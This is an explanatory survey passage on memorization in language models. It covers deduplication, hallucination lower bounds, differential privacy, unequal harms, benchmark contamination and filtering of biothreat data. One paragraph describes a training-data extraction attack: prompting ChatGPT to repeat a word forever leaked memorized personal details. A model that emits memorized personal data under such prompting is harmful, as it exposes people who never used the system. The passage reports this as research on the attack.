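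Ghosal and colleagues introduced memorization sinks in 2025. Each training document gets its own small set of neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that document. Details specific to the document tend to collect in these neurons, which the developer switches off after training. Ghosal and colleagues report that this reduces memorization in models with about a billion parameters without much loss of general ability. A fact that appears in only one document would presumably collect there too and be lost along with the document's wording.

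Deduplication is the cheapest method, since it removes copies and leaves the content. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. When Lee and colleagues removed near-duplicates from training data in 2021, their models emitted memorized text about a tenth as often, needed fewer training steps and were at least as accurate. Deduplication does not protect a phone number that appears on a single page, but it is hard to find an argument against removing identical copies of a web page. (There is a better argument against removing every repetition of a fact.)

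Preventing a model from memorizing rare items can also make it worse at handling new examples that contain them. In the digit-adding experiment of Zhou and colleagues, the best network's test loss on new pairs of characters seen only once in training was 0.14 when it memorized its training data and 0.64 when a strong penalty on large parameters prevented this. A simpler network's losses were 0.18 and 2.87. The penalty raised the training loss by less than 0.03 in both cases, so a developer tracking only training loss would have noticed little change. The penalty may also have damaged the networks in other ways.

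### Why models make up facts

A language model that has not learned a fact may invent one. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a lower bound on how often this happens for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. The bound applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match the frequencies in the source of the data. Ordinary training pushes a model towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

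The argument starts with an estimate that Alan Turing devised. The chance that the next statement from a source is missing from the training data is about equal to the share of training statements that appear exactly once. A calibrated model has to give these missing statements about that much probability in total. But it can't tell which of the statements it has never seen are true, and false ones far outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The result is

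hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of new statements from the same source would give birthdays that are missing from the training data. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements are also about such people. For these people, it picks the right date once in 365 times, so about 19.9% of all its birthday statements are false.

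The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real data contain errors, which probably makes real hallucination more frequent. The theorem does not apply to arithmetic or anything else that follows from rules. It also does not imply that models must invent references, because the titles of published papers usually appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one reason why models invent them anyway.

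Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied simple models that predict each word from the one before it. They trained the models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then repeated a small part of the training data, which makes a model overconfident about facts it has seen. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations.

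Miao and Kearns conclude that developers should not remove all duplicates. But repetition also makes models recite training text, and the benefit may be smaller than their best result suggests. When *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reran the film experiment with invented facts, the benefit was modest and uneven. Rewording a fact each time it recurs, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies, should help a model learn the fact without memorizing any exact wording.

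Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model cannot escape the limit by giving up calibration if it still produces statements that were not in its training data. Suppose there are a billion plausible statements that the model has not seen, and a million of them are true. If nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, each has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so almost every new statement the model produces is false. More training data does not solve the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

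This framework assumes that a model has no evidence about whether an unseen statement is true, so the model can avoid hallucinating only by repeating what it has read. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but not for sums or for conclusions that follow from known facts.

### Saying "I don't know" and looking things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may abstain. In their model, each question has one correct answer, picked at random, and the training data show some questions with that answer and others with "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%,

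error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model gives false answers at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, that minimum drops to about 7.7%, because the correction for chance is much larger.

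A calibrated model makes these errors even though its training data include examples of abstaining. People who write about someone's birthday usually know it, so the data contain many confident answers, and the model reproduces that confidence. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors but would be badly calibrated. The limit therefore applies to models just after pretraining, and later training can teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple system with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to every other question.

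They blame the persistence of hallucination on the way researchers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% sure. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which doesn't match its formula.)

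Retrieval, or looking facts up in a database, can also supply facts that a model hasn't memorized. Kalai and Vempala note that their analysis supports using retrieval even if the database contains only the training data. The curvature edit also supports it, since the edited model answered questions almost as well as before when given the source text. For rare facts, a developer can therefore replace much of the memorization in the parameters with good retrieval.

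Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right document, and a model can still misreport a document it has just read, although Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why it must. Retrieval also doesn't make private records safe, because the model may repeat whatever it finds. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* leaves private retrieval to future work, since it is hard to maintain a privacy guarantee while a system answers many questions about the same records.

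### Facts under differential privacy

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* (Ramesh, Pruthi et al.) measures how much differential privacy increases hallucination. Each model received the title of a Wikipedia article and wrote the article. A second model then split the text into claims and checked each one against the real article. The scores below are the average percentage of claims that the real article supported, for VaultGemma and three models trained without differential privacy.

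| Subject of the articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science, articles created after 2020 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B and VaultGemma trained on the same mixture of data, which suggests that missing documents don't explain the gap between them, though Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters. VaultGemma also scored only about as well as GPT-2 on the science articles, even though VaultGemma probably trained on them and GPT-2, which dates from 2019, can't have seen them.

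The effect was smaller when the researchers applied differential privacy only to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, it scored 32.9 before fine-tuning, 37.7 after fine-tuning without privacy, 33.8 at ε = 16 and 31.6 at ε = 8. At ε = 8, then, it had learned nothing measurable about these topics. Fine-tuning with privacy did not noticeably damage what the model knew from pretraining.

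The researchers also tested how often a fact has to recur before a private model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and trained a small GPT-2 model on them for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even at 60 appearances per pass, the highest number tested. A model that started from random parameters learned no facts at any ε below 1,311.

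The direction of the effect is more reliable than these thresholds, which should not be applied to large models. The experiment tested only five facts at each frequency, and noise swamps a fact much more easily in a small training run than in VaultGemma's, which used very large batches. VaultGemma has a stricter guarantee than any in the small experiment, but it scores well above GPT-2 on AI topics, so it must have learned something about them.

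The automatic scoring is also imperfect, since human judges agreed with it only moderately on whether the source supported a claim. But the judges did confirm the main result. Among the better articles, they found that the source supported 54% of the claims from the model fine-tuned without privacy and 32% of those from the model at ε = 16.

The private models learned less, but instead of saying less, they spread their probability over more tokens, so they kept writing confident sentences and more often chose a wrong name or date. The most obvious remedy is later training that teaches a private model to abstain, but the researchers did not test whether this works.

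### Errors that fall on small groups

When limiting memorization makes a model less accurate on rare cases, those cases often come from particular groups of people. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained a network to classify faces by gender. It was less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap. They found similar effects on text. An unfamiliar face produces a large gradient because the network gets it wrong. Differentially private training clips that gradient and adds noise, and the data contain too few similar faces to outweigh the noise.

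Feldman's theory explains why this should happen with any limit on memorization. Suppose a collection has 90,000 photographs of one group and 1,000 of another. Each group appears in 1,000 equally common kinds of picture, which differ in age, lighting and angle. The larger group averages 90 photographs of each kind. The smaller group averages one, and about 37% of its kinds appear exactly once. If a classifier can't memorize those single examples and gets their kinds wrong, its accuracy falls by up to 37 percentage points on the smaller group and hardly at all on the larger one. Overall accuracy falls by only about 0.4 points, so it barely reflects the smaller group's loss.

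The loss is smaller if what the classifier learns from the larger group carries over to the smaller one, as it presumably does for lighting and angle. Later studies suggest that developers can reduce the loss. Hansen and colleagues reported in 2024 that differential privacy widened the gaps between groups under ordinary training but narrowed them when the training method prioritized the worst-served group. De Oliveira and colleagues found that the gaps usually shrank or barely changed with network designs chosen to suit private training. Limiting memorization therefore carries a serious risk of unequal harm, but the harm is not inevitable. A developer can detect unequal harm only by measuring accuracy for each group separately.

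### Leaks when there is no limit

When memorization isn't limited, it harms the people whose personal details the model repeats. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to print training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI had trained the model to behave as an assistant, which made it look much less likely to recite training data than it was.

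Ordinary users rarely see memorized personal information, but one successful attack is enough to expose someone's address, and the people affected are not usually the users. A developer who considers only ordinary use might therefore underestimate the risk.

### Memorized test answers

Memorization can also make models look more capable than they are. Benchmark questions are usually public, so they can end up in the training data with their answers, and a high score may then reflect recall. This matters for safety because developers and regulators use test scores to judge what a model can do.

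The size of the effect is hard to measure. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found much of the question's wording online along with the correct answer for 13.8% of them. They then reworded 100 questions and tested six models on them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrased questions, and to 54.5% when the question described its subject indirectly.

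This is weak evidence of memorization. GPT-4o did better on the paraphrased questions than on the originals, and an indirect description can make a question harder for anybody. One model scored 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the test. A different probe gives more convincing evidence. The researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a question and asked the models to supply it, and on average the models reproduced its exact wording 14% of the time. Some of these matches could be guesses, but many of the wrong answers are hard to guess.

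Researchers can also be wrong to suspect that models have memorized a benchmark. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight programming models on 19 collections of tasks by making small changes to each prompt that a person would ignore. A model that has memorized a solution should fail abruptly when the prompt changes. Many researchers suspect that two of the collections, Defects4J and CVEFixes, have leaked into training data, but the models were less sensitive to changes on them than on comparable tasks. Djiré and colleagues read this as evidence of real generalization. It could also mean that the models did so badly on the original prompts that their scores had little room to fall. They also acknowledge that high sensitivity can reflect missing knowledge instead of memorization.

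*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* separates recall from skill more cleanly by testing models on 1,500 positions in three equal groups. The first group comes from openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, the second from playing 20 random legal moves, and the third from placing pieces on the board at random. The table gives the share of illegal moves at each model's lowest reasoning setting.

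| Model | Well-known openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

A person who knows the rules should be able to follow them in an unfamiliar position, so testing these models only on openings would greatly overstate their grasp of the game. Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were notation errors rather than rule violations, but the overall pattern held when the researchers read the moves in a second notation.

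The study scores each chess move by how much it worsens the position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counts illegal moves as 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 51 to 12 on well-known openings and from about 846 to 299 on randomly placed pieces. Because the relative improvement was smaller in the random positions, the researchers suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorized knowledge. I find this unconvincing, because the absolute improvement in those positions was more than ten times as large. The tests cover only models released up to February 2026, so the scores will become outdated, but the method will remain useful because anyone can generate new random positions that no model has seen.

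### Choosing what to leave out

A developer can also keep dangerous material, such as instructions for making biological weapons, out of the training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subjects related to biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than models trained on the material and then trained to suppress it.

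The same models could use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. The curvature edit would lead us to expect this, since answering from a supplied text hardly depends on stored facts. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find. It protects less when the model can search the web, because retrieval would supply the missing dangerous information, as it does missing rare facts. Differential privacy cannot replace filtering here, because it does not prevent a model from learning a method that many textbooks describe.

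Filtering works on a topic that a developer can recognize in advance. A blanket limit on memorization also removes things nobody meant to remove, so the choice between them depends on which harm is worse in a given use. For example, a hospital might want a model to draft discharge summaries. Trained on patients' records without a limit, the model might reveal a named patient's diagnosis. Trained with strong differential privacy, it may learn little from the records and invent a dose. A leaked diagnosis can't be taken back, while a doctor can check the dose against the record.

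That favours strictly limiting how much the model memorizes from patient records, or not training on them at all and having the model look up each patient's record under the hospital's usual access rules. But medical textbooks name few patients, and a model that hasn't learned the rare diseases they describe will fail people who have those diseases. So the hospital has good reason to want a model that memorized the textbooks and never trained on the records.
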